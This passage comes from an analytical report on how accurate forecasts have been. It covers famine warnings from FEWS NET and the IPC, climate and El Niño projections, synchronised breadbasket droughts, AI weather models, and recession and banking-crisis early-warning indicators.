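Differences in how studies treat aid may explain why one found mostly underestimates and others mostly overestimates. FEWS NET marks places where conditions would have been worse without aid. Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the reported phase in those places to what it would have been without aid, so that successful relief would not count against a warning. However, FEWS NET's analysts already account for planned aid in their projections. If the projections were not adjusted in the same way, some correct ones would look too mild.

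Even the two figures from Seyffer and colleagues are not directly comparable. They usually checked a FEWS NET projection against conditions in the first month of the period it covered, but an IPC projection against conditions in the month after its period ended. They had 24 pairs of reports for FEWS NET and 12 for the IPC, and the FEWS NET projections were generally made further in advance. The difference of 2.7 points is too small to say which system was better.

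All the evaluations also treat the later classification as the truth, though it is itself a judgement, usually by the organisation that made the projection. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) examines about 10,000 IPC assessments from 2017 to 2023, covering roughly a billion people, and concludes that they tend to understate how many people are hungry and how severe their hunger is. If so, some of the projections that evaluators marked as too severe were accurate, and the later classifications were too low. The tendency to overestimate is therefore less certain than the agreement between studies suggests.

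### Somalia in 2011 and 2022

For eleven months before the Somali famine of 2011, which killed more than 250,000 people, analysts warned of drought and a growing crisis. Krishnamurthy Reddiar, drawing on a 2012 review by Hillbruner and Moloney, reports that the main response began only after the famine had started. Decision-makers distrusted probabilistic rainfall forecasts, and the warnings gave no estimate of how many people might die. The armed group al-Shabaab was also restricting aid agencies' work.

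The 2011 warning was correct, and a better hit rate would not have saved anyone. A more specific forecast might have, since a projected death toll is harder to ignore than a chance of poor rain. But it would also have been easier to get wrong, and a large error could have made people trust the forecasters less the next time.

Donors acted earlier in the next major drought, which lasted from 2020 to 2023 and brought five failed rainy seasons in a row. FEWS NET (2022) reports that USAID promised more than $39 million in extra aid after FEWS NET and three other agencies issued a joint alert, and American aid later reached hundreds of millions of dollars. In September 2022 the IPC partners projected famine in parts of the Bay region before the end of the year. Aid expanded further, and the partners never classified any area as in famine.

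Counting that projection as a false alarm would be misleading. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London later estimated that Somalia had about 43,000 more deaths than usual in 2022, around half of them children under five. Many people can die in a drought without any area meeting the IPC's strict definition of famine, and aid probably kept some areas below that threshold.

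Aid can explain why a predicted famine did not occur only where enough of it arrived in time, which an evaluator can check. In 2018, the easing of the drought explains the excess of severe projections at least as well as aid does.

### The global warnings of 2020 and 2022

Global totals get more attention than district maps but are harder to grade. In April 2020 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) warned that COVID-19 could raise the number of people in acute food insecurity from 135 million in 2019 to 265 million by the end of 2020 unless governments acted quickly. The *Global Report on Food Crises*, an annual count by UN agencies and their partners, later put the number for 2020 at 155 million in 55 countries, an increase of 20 million compared with the 130 million implied by the warning.

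WFP's 2020 warning was almost certainly too high. Its projection covered low- and middle-income countries in general, so part of the gap could lie in countries that the report left out. But those countries would have needed another 110 million acutely hungry people, which seems implausible because that is more than two-thirds of the total in the 55 countries that the report included for having food crises. The warning was also conditional, and emergency spending by governments probably prevented some hunger. Still, FEWS NET made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. Bertetti and colleagues found that its accuracy fell furthest for projections made in the summer of 2020, mostly because analysts overestimated the immediate effect of the pandemic. In Yemen and Sudan, for instance, they projected Phase 4 in places that did not reach it.

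The 2022 warning is harder to judge because its total can't be directly compared with the later count. After Russia invaded Ukraine, WFP said that 345 million people in 82 countries were acutely food insecure or at high risk of becoming so. The later count for 2022 was 258 million in 58 countries. Different coverage could explain the whole gap if the other 24 countries averaged 3.6 million acutely food insecure people each, which is less than the average of 4.4 million in the 58 counted countries. The uncounted countries probably had milder problems on average, but WFP's total also included people who were only at risk.

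The set of countries covered has continued to change. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) gives a total of 266 million people in acute food insecurity in 2025, or 22.9 percent of the population analysed, across only 47 countries. The share was almost the same in 2022, at 22.7 percent, when the list of countries was much longer. A forecaster who wants a global figure that can be graded should name the countries in advance, or forecast the share of people in them who will be in Phase 3 or worse.

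### Machine-learning forecasts

Persistence already predicts stable places well, so a statistical model would be most useful for predicting changes of phase. Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger report the most favourable evidence in *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023). They searched 11.2 million news articles for terms linked to hunger, such as "floods" and "pests", and kept 167 whose frequency in a district's news helped predict that district's phase. They gave these frequencies to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on 21 countries between 2009 and 2020. They defined an outbreak as a rise to Phase 3 or worse that lasted at least two assessments.

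FEWS NET's analysts foresaw 51 percent of outbreaks, and 29 percent of their warnings were false alarms. When the researchers set their models to give 20 percent false alarms, one using conventional measures such as rainfall, food prices and conflict deaths predicted 62 percent of the 1,852 outbreaks. Adding news coverage raised this to 91 percent. In the Somali district of Jamaame, the share of news mentioning violence began to rise five months before conditions jumped from Phase 2 to Phase 4 in 2011, but the conflict database recorded no deaths there until the following summer.

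These results are impressive, but they probably overstate how accurate the models would be in live use. The researchers seem to have used the test results to choose the warning threshold that gave 20 percent false alarms, which a live forecaster could not do. FEWS NET's analysts had to commit to one phase in advance. The model was also less accurate in places with little news coverage, and war or censorship can reduce coverage when it is most useful.

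A test in the Horn of Africa was much less encouraging. In *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*, Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data for Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia up to 2019 and tested it on the years to 2022, including the start of the great drought. With up to three months' notice, the model predicted about 20 percent of the 96 crises that began in herding areas and 20–50 percent of the 22 in areas that mix herding and crops. FEWS NET did about equally well in those areas. The model predicted none of the 35 crises in crop-farming areas, where FEWS NET predicted roughly 25–65 percent. It also badly underestimated hunger in Ethiopia's Tigray region after war began there in November 2020.

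They describe the number of false alarms as low, at around 5 percent of all cases without a new crisis. That is different from the share of warnings that were wrong. The test covered 82 herding areas with perhaps ten assessments of each, so a 5 percent rate would mean about 36 false alarms alongside 19 correct warnings. The scoring was strict, though, since a crisis that began one assessment later than predicted counted as both a false alarm and a miss.

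*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test so far, covering 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. Its models predicted whether an area would be in Phase 3 or worse three, six and nine months later. In areas where the phase varied over time, the best model had a Brier score of 0.16 against IPC classifications and 0.14 against FEWS NET's, significantly better than persistence. Part of this advantage arises because a persistence forecast can only be 0 or 100 percent, and the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily.

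Predicting that an area will be in crisis is also easier than predicting that it will enter one. Machefer and colleagues also tried to predict escalation and Phase 4, but had too few cases for the models to be reliable, so they limited the rest of their analysis to whether a crisis was present.

Their results for Afghanistan show how the rarity of crises affects the scores. On a common measure of how well a model picks out crises, theirs scored 0.96 against IPC classifications and only 0.40 against FEWS NET's. A forecaster with no skill scores about the same as the share of cases in crisis, which was 0.91 in the IPC data and 0.29 in FEWS NET's. The model therefore improved on guessing by about 0.05 with the IPC data and 0.11 with FEWS NET's, a larger gain despite the lower score.

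In the same study, the factors that best predicted crises were not necessarily the ones that caused them, so such a model could mislead anyone using it to decide where to intervene. The level of food prices was the model's most useful predictor, but it had no detectable causal effect on the chance of a crisis three months later. High prices may simply be common in places that are often in crisis, which would make them useful for forecasting even if they don't cause crises. Conflict events were among the weakest predictors, yet a sharp increase in them raised the chance of a crisis three months later by an estimated 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict database. A sharp shortage of rain raised it by an estimated 1.9 points. These causal estimates are fairly small, and Machefer and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could account for some of them.

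These tests suggest that models can match human analysts in some regions and may do better where there is plenty of local news. They do not show that models are better at predicting changes in IPC phase, because the most successful model has only been tested on past data. Pedersen's CERES, which has published weekly probabilities for 43 countries since March 2026, could allow a live test, since anyone can compare its permanent record with later IPC phases. But the accuracy figures in Pedersen's paper come from four well-known crises that he had in mind when he set up the model.

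### The interruption of FEWS NET in 2025

In January 2025 a freeze on USAID funding temporarily shut FEWS NET down. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* describes the effect on the Somali Red Crescent, which planned to release drought aid when a rainfall index and FEWS NET's projections both crossed set levels. The projections stopped just after this plan was triggered, so the Red Crescent and its partners had to ask whether they could use the IPC's projections instead.

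Seyffer and colleagues found that FEWS NET and the IPC gave almost identical accounts of current conditions in Somalia but different projections. In some districts, FEWS NET had projected Phase 4 or 5 for 20–30 percent of months, and the IPC for no more than 10 percent. A plan designed around FEWS NET would therefore release money less often if it used the IPC's figures with the same threshold. To switch, its designers would need to rerun the plan over the past decade with IPC data and choose a lower threshold.

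The shutdown also matters for machine learning, because most models are trained on FEWS NET's classifications and use the latest one as an input. Busker and colleagues' model became much less accurate at a lead time of four months, probably because it no longer had the previous assessment. Machefer and colleagues had better results with methods that tolerate missing data, which lost at most 7 percentage points on any measure without the last known phase. Such a model could fill a gap of a few months, but people would still have to classify hunger on the ground to update the model and check its forecasts.

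## How accurate forecasts of joint climate extremes have been

Errors in weather forecasts carry over into the hunger forecasts that rely on them, as happened with FEWS NET's forecasts in the Greater Horn of Africa. Climate science's reputation for accuracy comes mostly from projections of global warming over decades. A grain-importing country has more use for a forecast of next season's rain and an estimate of how often several exporting regions have a bad year together, but success at one of these three tasks is weak evidence of skill at another.

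### Projections of average warming

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with observed temperatures through 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool. A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate these causes, they also compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

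"Consistent" here means that the 95 percent margin of error on the difference includes zero, so a short or noisy record makes the test easier to pass. Several models from the 1970s also passed partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. They ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them warm too much for a given forcing, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. This is still a better record than any other in this field, because the modellers published their numbers decades before anyone could check them.

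Climate models have a weaker record on the regional changes that matter to farmers. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well models reproduce 27 observed trends. They rated ten as successes, including the rise in global temperature. For seven others, models got the direction right but not the size, and four were too uncertain to judge. The remaining six, which models got wrong, include the rapid rise in summer heat in western and central Europe, the trend in humidity in dry regions, and the pattern of warming across the tropical Pacific, which influences rainfall far away.

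Global temperature then set records in 2023 and 2024 that surprised many climate scientists, even allowing for the El Niño that began in 2023. Simpson and colleagues put 2024 at 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 average, compared with long-term warming of about 1.2°C. A forecast that 2024 would match the long-term trend would therefore have been about a quarter of a degree too low. That is a large error for a one-year forecast, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of projections over decades, because single years vary around any trend. One reason for concern is that the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits has grown faster since 2001 than models simulate. If this continues, part of the surprise may turn out to have been due to faster warming and not just a temporary warm spell.

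### El Niño forecasts by lead time

El Niño and its cool counterpart, La Niña, are the main reason forecasters can predict much about a season's rainfall months ahead. An El Niño begins when the surface of the central and eastern tropical Pacific is at least 0.5°C warmer than average over three months. Since 2002, the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University has archived forecasts of this temperature from research groups around the world, so evaluators can check predictions made before the outcome was known.

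*Real-time ENSO forecast skill evaluated over the last two decades* (Ehsan, L'Heureux and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 253 of these monthly forecasts of ENSO, the El Niño–La Niña cycle. A forecaster at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration summarises the results in *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?* Models based on the physics of the ocean and atmosphere correctly predicted more than about 60 percent of El Niño onsets up to three months ahead, and 30–40 percent at longer lead times. For La Niña, they correctly predicted 40–60 percent of onsets up to two months ahead, falling to 20 percent or fewer and eventually none as lead times increased. Statistical models, which extrapolate from past patterns, were worse at predicting onsets.

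There were only seven events of each kind, so one more hit would raise a hit rate by 14 percentage points. The figures also leave out false alarms.

Forecast skill depends on the time of year as well as on lead time. IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2026) says that ENSO events tend to develop between April and June and to peak between October and February. By August, a forecaster can usually see that an event has started and needs only to judge how it will grow. In March there may be no visible sign of an event, and small disturbances can still decide whether one develops. Climatologists call this the *spring predictability barrier*. Statistical forecasts issued just before or during the northern spring lost skill rapidly for early summer and beyond. Those issued late in the year, which had to predict past the following spring, had correlations with the outcome as low as 0.3, meaning that the weakest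 explained less than a tenth of the variation. The barrier is a problem for southern Africa, where an aid agency that wants to buy food cheaply before the rains fail would have to commit money around the time when forecasts are worst.

Machine learning has weakened the spring predictability barrier in ENSO forecasts but has not removed it. *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (2025) reports correlations above 0.7 up to 12 months ahead, more than five months further than physics-based models. But *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026) finds that deep learning still does worse for spring months than for the rest of the year. A model can also have a high correlation and still give late warnings, because most months fall in the middle of an event or between events. The model in *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO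 phase* (2025) has skill up to two years ahead, yet it missed the start of several events at a lead time of five months.

The best record of real-time long-range forecasts belongs to a method based on links between temperatures at many points in the Pacific. In *Evaluation of the Real-time El Niño Forecasts by the Climate Network Approach*, the method's developers report that between 2011 and 2022 it predicted both El Niño onsets about a year ahead, with one false alarm, and that in June 2022 it correctly forecast a third. Four years chosen at random from that period would include all three onsets only about 2 or 3 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but the record covers only three events, and many other groups have issued forecasts whose failures attract less notice.

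A correct El Niño forecast still leaves local rainfall uncertain, as Ethiopia's drought of 2015–2016 showed. But it is especially useful for anticipating compound events, because El Niño shifts the odds of extreme weather in several places at once. El Niño tends to dry out both Indonesia and southern Africa, for example, so a forecaster who expects it has reason to raise the estimated chance of drought in both.

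### A model can be right about each region and wrong about both

Suppose two grain-exporting regions each have a poor harvest in 20 years out of 100. The same weather pattern often damages both, so their bad years tend to coincide. Suppose also that a model reproduces the 20 poor harvests in each region but simulates their timing independently.

| Harvests | Years in the real world | Years in the model |
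|---|---|---|
| Poor in both regions | 10 | 4 |
| Poor in the north only | 10 | 16 |
| Poor in the south only | 10 | 16 |
| Poor in neither | 70 | 64 |

The model shows no error when each region is tested separately, and its average combined harvest for the two regions is also correct. But it underestimates how often both harvests fail in the same year, predicting four such years in the century instead of ten. In those years, a country that buys from the south when the north fails, or vice versa, will be unable to rely on either.

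Standard practice can produce this kind of error. Modellers usually adjust a climate model's output so that the temperature and rainfall in each place match the historical record overall. This *bias adjustment* can still leave errors in the few weeks when one weather pattern stretches across several continents, even though it corrects the output for ordinary weeks.

### The jet stream and simultaneous low yields

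The jet stream, a fast, high-altitude wind that circles the globe from west to east, is the pattern that matters most for the northern grain belts. When it meanders strongly, it forms a chain of waves that can hold hot, dry air over some regions and cool, wet air over others for days or weeks. In July 2022 a wavy jet caused five simultaneous heatwaves in the northern hemisphere.

*Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* (Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models capture the whole chain from wind to harvest. It looked at two wind patterns, one with five waves around the hemisphere and one with seven, and counted an event whenever the waves were unusually large for a summer week. It found 62 five-wave and 54 seven-wave events between 1960 and 2014. It also examined wheat and maize yields in North America, western Europe, eastern Europe, India and East Asia, which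 together grow about two-thirds of the world's maize and 70 percent of its wheat.

The climate models put the bends of the jet stream in roughly the right places but made the weather under them too mild. For the seven-wave pattern, the correlation between simulated and observed values was 0.89 for north–south winds but only 0.35 for ground-level temperatures. For the five-wave pattern, the temperature correlation was 0.03. The models simulated rainfall even less accurately. Bias adjustment hardly helped.

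The error carried through to estimates of crop losses. In years with more than one seven-wave event, observed yields fell by as much as 7 percent in East Asia, 6 percent in North America and 3 percent in eastern Europe. A crop model that used the climate models' simulated weather showed almost no average loss. For the five-wave pattern, the crop model's average loss looked right, but only because it overestimated the loss in North America and underestimated losses elsewhere.

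Kornhuber and colleagues also ran the crop model with observed weather instead of simulated weather. The simulated crop losses in North America, eastern Europe and India then fell within the margin of error, which suggests that the earlier errors there came mostly from the climate models. In East Asia and western Europe, the crop model was still wrong with observed weather.

To measure how far the waves synchronise bad years, they compared how often two regions both had below-trend yields in years with more than one event and in years with none. For North America and western Europe under the seven-wave pattern, both regions fell below trend in 6 of 15 wavy years and 5 of 20 calm ones:

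(6/15) / (5/20) = 1.6

In calm years, both regions fell below trend one year in four, as expected if each had an even chance of a below-trend year and the two were unconnected. Waves raised that rate to 40 percent. In an article for the news site Carbon Brief, reposted in thinc.blog's *Climate Blind Spots*, Kornhuber says the probability tripled in some regions.

These ratios are based on few years of data. For North America and western Europe, a gap at least as wide as the one observed would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The five regions form ten pairs, each with a ratio for two wave patterns, so chance has probably inflated the highest of the twenty ratios. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single ratio. Waves generally made joint low yields more likely and joint high yields less likely, and the difference was statistically significant. However, "low"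 means anything below trend, so a threefold rise in the chance of two low yields does not mean that two failed harvests became three times as likely.

The full study found that crop models mostly reproduce the coincidence of low yields across regions, especially for the five-wave pattern, and chiefly understate the size of the losses, so the paper's title can mislead readers about what the models got wrong. *Preferred rossby waves and risks of synchronized heatwaves and harvest failures*, an earlier conference abstract by Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues (2022), had said that the models understate how far yields in different regions vary together. Understating the losses is a slightly different error from the one in the two-region example, but the result for an importer is similar, because a model that dates the joint bad years correctly but makes them too mild will also lead to too small a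 grain reserve.

### Drought across many breadbaskets

Accurate forecasts of joint climate extremes matter because a few regions grow much of the world's food. According to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*, nine countries and regions grew 56 percent of the world's wheat, 56 percent of its maize and 73 percent of its soybeans in 2012.

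*Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) estimated the chance of a year in which the area of the world's maize land in drought is at least 5 percent larger than the previous record. It used six climate models, each run many times from slightly different starting points. With intermediate emissions, the chance of at least one such year between 2026 and 2099 was 52 percent, although individual models ranged from 32 to 80 percent. With high emissions, it was 60 percent. For 2026–2055 alone, the average was at least 28 percent, compared with about 3 percent if soils were not drying.

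A 28 percent chance over thirty years, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year, so someone forecasting the next two years should start from about 2 percent.

With intermediate emissions, about 73 percent of the global records occurred without a comparable record in any single region. In a hypothetical case, six regions of equal size have each had a drought covering 60 percent of their maize land, but in different years, and the worst global total so far is 35 percent. If drought then covers 45 percent of the maize land in every region in the same year, it breaks the global record by ten percentage points but no regional record. Analysts who watch each region for an unprecedented drought would miss it. The 73 percent figure depends on how drought is defined, and it fell to about 42 percent under a stricter definition.

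In these simulations, soils in Brazil, Europe and the United States become drier on average. Kornhuber and colleagues found no projected increase in the average size of jet-stream waves. Most of the added risk in the models therefore comes from each region being in drought more often, which makes their droughts overlap more often. Since the models make the weather under the waves too mild, they may also understate how strongly droughts cluster. The estimates cover only moisture in the top ten centimetres of soil, and irrigation or deeper water could protect some harvests.

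Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026) show in *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* that climate extremes are hard to project even when global temperature is known. They compared 42 models at the same 2°C of warming. By their definition, the world's breadbaskets were in drought 20 percent of the time before industrialisation. At 2°C, that share was unchanged in some models and above 70 percent in others. Ten of the 42 projected more drought at 2°C than the average model does at 4°C. Natural variability explained little of the spread, so better models could narrow it, and some of the extreme models may prove implausible. The researchers also warn against maps that show the worst projection for each place, because those projections come from different simulations and do not all occur together in any one of them.

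All of this work tests models against the past or compares them with one another. None of it provides a record like IRI's, in which researchers made forecasts before the events and someone later checked their accuracy.

### What AI weather models have improved

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI models now rival physics-based models up to about a month ahead. The AI models can do worse on record-breaking extremes, which by definition are missing from their training data.

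Beucler and colleagues found that AI models traced the path of Typhoon Saola in 2023 realistically for the first few days but forecast its strength poorly. One likely reason is that the weather records used to train such models are also inaccurate about the strength of tropical storms. A second, much simpler model recovered much of the missing skill by estimating wind speed and air pressure from the conditions the first model had forecast around the storm. The coarse global forecast therefore contained useful information about the storm's strength that it did not show directly.

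Farmers have benefited as well. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) shows that AI models captured the early start of India's 2025 monsoon and the long dry spell that followed, which could have killed seedlings planted at the first rain. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that the AI system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is ten times faster than the centre's physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. But the physics-based system's unadjusted forecasts were substantially more accurate at every lead time in that comparison, although statistical correction removed much of the difference.

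The advantage shrinks beyond two weeks. ECMWF runs a public contest in which teams submit real-time forecasts three and four weeks ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five models beat the historical average at both lead times in autumn 2025, and seven did the following winter. The leading entry beat ECMWF's physics-based model on temperature, pressure and rainfall, but it worked by correcting that model's forecasts. The best system that used no physics-based forecast clearly beat ECMWF's model only on rainfall.

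In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2026) ran GenCast, a leading AI weather model, from each 1 November to the end of February. GenCast doesn't model the ocean, so they first assumed that any unusual warmth or coolness in the sea on the starting date would last all winter. The model produced many of the right rainfall patterns for El Niño and La Niña, but its probabilities were little better than the historical average, and ECMWF's seasonal system was more accurate in the tropics. When they gave GenCast the sea temperatures that actually occurred, which no real forecaster would have, its probabilities became about as reliable as ECMWF's. GenCast therefore simulates the atmosphere well enough for seasonal forecasting, and a version with a skilful ocean model might do well.

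Better local forecasts do not automatically give better joint ones. Beucler and colleagues note that developers often train AI models with a score that rewards accurate probabilities separately for each variable, and sometimes for each place. A model can do well on that score and still misjudge how often two places are dry together, like the model in the two-region example. Some newer designs generate whole weather maps that are more internally consistent. With any of these designs, anyone who needs the chance of drought in two regions at once should count how many of the simulated futures contain both droughts, and check that method against past seasons, before relying on the separate probabilities.

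## How accurate forecasts of recessions and financial crises have been

Economists have documented their real-time forecasts better than researchers have documented forecasts of joint climate extremes. Consensus Economics regularly surveys private forecasters on each economy's expected growth this year and next, and the IMF publishes its own growth forecasts every April and October. Finance ministries use such forecasts to plan budgets and borrowing, so an unexpected recession can leave a government short of money just when it needs to import food.

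### The recession record

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared both sets of forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12 percent. The table shows the average private forecast, and any forecast of falling output counts as a warning.

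| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen | Recessions missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | 88.1% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 | 88.0% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 69 | 27 | 92.6% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 | 94.8% |
| Always "no recession" | 0 | 153 | 0 | 88.3% |

In April of the year before, forecasters expected only 5 of the 153 recessions. They also correctly expected growth in 1,145 other cases, so they were right in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, or 88.1 percent. Always predicting "no recession" would have been right in 1,153 cases, or 88.3 percent. By October of the recession year, forecasters recognised 118 of the recessions but still expected growth in the other 35 cases.

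Persistence forecasts, which assume that next year will be like this one, predict recessions badly, though they are very hard to beat for hunger. Only 47 of the 153 recessions that An and colleagues list came directly after another recession year in the same country. Someone who knew how each year had turned out and predicted the same for the next would have caught those 47, raised about 100 false alarms and been right 84 percent of the time overall. Most of these recessions lasted a single calendar year, so a forecaster had to foresee the turning point.

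Private forecasters' record improved slightly after 2007. In April of the year before each recession, they had predicted none of the 70 recessions through 2007 and 5 of the 83 since. But 40 of those 83 happened in 2009, as one financial crisis spread around the world, so the 153 recessions provide far fewer than 153 independent tests of forecasting.

The IMF did about as well as the private forecasters. It predicted 6 of the recessions in its forecasts from April of the year before and 17 in its forecasts from that October. Its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with the private forecasters' errors, so their agreement is little extra reason to trust a forecast.

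### Why forecasters miss recessions

Part of the poor record arises because these forecasters publish a single figure for growth instead of a probability. Suppose an economy will grow by 3 percent without a recession and shrink by 2 percent with one. A forecaster who thinks a recession is 40 percent likely, more than three times the base rate, would expect average growth of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2, or 1 percent. The average falls below zero only when a recession is more than 60 percent likely. The count of 5 therefore shows that forecasters were almost never confident of a recession that far ahead, though they may often have seen a danger of one.

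By October of the year before a recession, forecasters had lowered their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but the cuts were much too small. Their forecasts that April had overestimated growth in the recession year by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and their October forecasts still overestimated it by 4.8. These averages probably exaggerate the forecasters' bias, because errors in years when output fell will be mostly optimistic even if the forecasts are unbiased across all years.

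An and colleagues suggest three explanations for why forecasters miss recessions and don't choose firmly between them. Forecasters may lack information, because data arrive late, economic models rarely produce large swings, and some recessions follow shocks that are themselves hard to predict. They may lack incentives, because wrongly predicting a recession may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than correctly predicting one helps it. Or they may be too slow to change their minds; the economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that people take in good and bad news gradually.

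One revision to a growth forecast partly predicts the next, which would not happen if forecasters used new information at once. When private forecasters cut a growth forecast by one point between October and April, they tended to cut it by another 0.35 points by the following October. For the IMF, the further cut was 0.21 points. In recession years, however, the link between successive revisions was too weak to distinguish from zero, so the evidence of slow revision is weaker for the recessions that forecasters missed than for forecasts in general.

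Forecasters also missed booms. In December of an unusually good year, their growth forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues think this points to missing information more than to weak incentives, but missed booms don't distinguish the two explanations well, because a forecaster afraid to stand out would also underestimate booms. The 2023 false alarm that Mouynes mentions shows that forecasters aren't always reluctant to predict a recession.

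Recessions that follow banking crises are especially hard to forecast. Loungani and Tamirisa (2009), in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, examined private forecasts for 78 economies from 1989 to 2008. In advanced economies, forecasters overestimated growth by 3.0 percentage points in recessions that came a year after a banking crisis, compared with 1.3 points in recessions generally. In emerging and developing economies, the figures were 6.2 and 4.6. The comparison for advanced economies is rough because the sample contained only five banking crises there. The differences were smaller after currency and debt crises, which is consistent with An and colleagues' finding that excluding recessions linked to those crises hardly changed their results.

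### Optimistic forecasts as an amplifier

In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) checked the IMF's October forecasts for the following year across all its member countries from 1990 to 2016. The IMF foresaw 258 of 1,094 recessions, or 24 percent, and 198 of the 456 recessions it forecast never came. The 24 percent hit rate is about twice what An and colleagues found for the IMF at the same lead time, probably because the definitions differ. Beaudry and Willems counted a recession whenever output per person fell. By that definition, a country is in recession if its population grows by 2.5 percent a year and its economy by 2 percent, so the IMF could foresee that recession without predicting a fall in total output.

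They also found that the IMF overestimated the next year's growth by an average of 0.58 points. They tested whether such optimism does harm, since a government that expects fast growth may borrow more than it can repay. But it is hard to establish that optimistic forecasts cause recessions, because an unexpected recession automatically makes the earlier forecast look too optimistic.

To get around this, Beaudry and Willems relied on the IMF's regular rotation of the officials who lead its country teams. They estimated each official's optimism from that person's forecasts for other countries. If an official had covered Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, for example, they used only the Albanian and Thai forecasts to predict how optimistic the Rwandan ones would be. Countries assigned an optimist tended to get more optimistic forecasts. Those forecasts made later recessions, budget problems and trouble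 paying foreign bills more likely, apparently because governments and private borrowers took on more debt.

The method works only if the IMF does not tend to send optimists to countries heading for trouble. Beaudry and Willems know of no case in which an official's optimism affected an assignment, and to match optimists with such countries the IMF would have had to know both who the optimists were and which countries were prone to recession, so the result seems fairly convincing. It also means that an overly optimistic growth forecast can make later shocks more harmful, because the debt it encourages leaves a country less able to cope with the next drought or rise in interest rates.

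### Early-warning models

Other models estimate how vulnerable a country is to a crisis rather than predicting growth. Economists built many of them in the 1990s, when currency crises hit Europe, Mexico and Asia. A typical model combines indicators such as foreign-currency reserves, credit growth and the exchange rate, and gives a warning when the combined risk passes a threshold.

These models fitted past crises much better than they predicted new ones. When researchers tested one prominent model on later data, it gave a warning in only 25 percent of the months that preceded a crisis, and 63 percent of its alarms were false. With a threshold that allowed fewer false alarms, it gave a warning in 4 percent of pre-crisis months.

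In 1999, IMF staff began tracking several currency-crisis models in use. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one of the two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on the other was unclear, and two private-sector models with short horizons generally did poorly. Four models are too few to show that crises are easier to predict over long horizons, but the results are valuable because the staff followed the models as events unfolded.

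After the crisis of 2008, the IMF separated the search for dangers from its main forecast. *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) describes the Early Warning Exercise, which the IMF runs with the Financial Stability Board, an international body concerned with financial regulation. The exercise is meant to identify unlikely but damaging events, how officials could recognise them early, and what policies these events would require. This is useful for planning, but a list of dangers without probabilities has the same drawback as the World Economic Forum's rankings.

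In *A Systematic Review of Early Warning Systems in Finance*, Namaki, Eyvazloo and Ramtinnia (2023) found 616 articles, more than 90 percent of them published after 2006, and a recent shift toward machine learning. They note that publications may increase after each major crisis. If so, many models are designed with the last crisis in mind and may well miss the next one.

### Credit booms combined with asset-price booms

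The most encouraging results come from a simple indicator. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) studied banking crises in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30 percent amid widespread bank failures, or when there was a banking panic. They placed a country in the business "red zone" if, over the previous three years, its growth in business debt was in the top fifth of all country-years (a rise of about 9 percent of GDP or more) and its growth in share prices was in the top third. For the household red zone, they ranked growth in household debt and house prices in the same way.

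| Conditions | Crisis within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 13.3% | 26.7% | 45.3% | 48.0% |
| Household red zone | 14.0% | 26.3% | 36.8% | 41.2% |
| Middling growth in business debt and share prices | 4.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 10.2% |

Fast growth in business debt and share prices together is a stronger warning of a crisis than fast growth in either alone. When business debt grew fast but share prices grew at a middling rate, a crisis followed within three years 19 percent of the time. When share prices grew fast but debt did not, the figure was 11 percent. One interpretation is that when both rise together, lenders have become too optimistic and lend freely against assets whose prices later fall.

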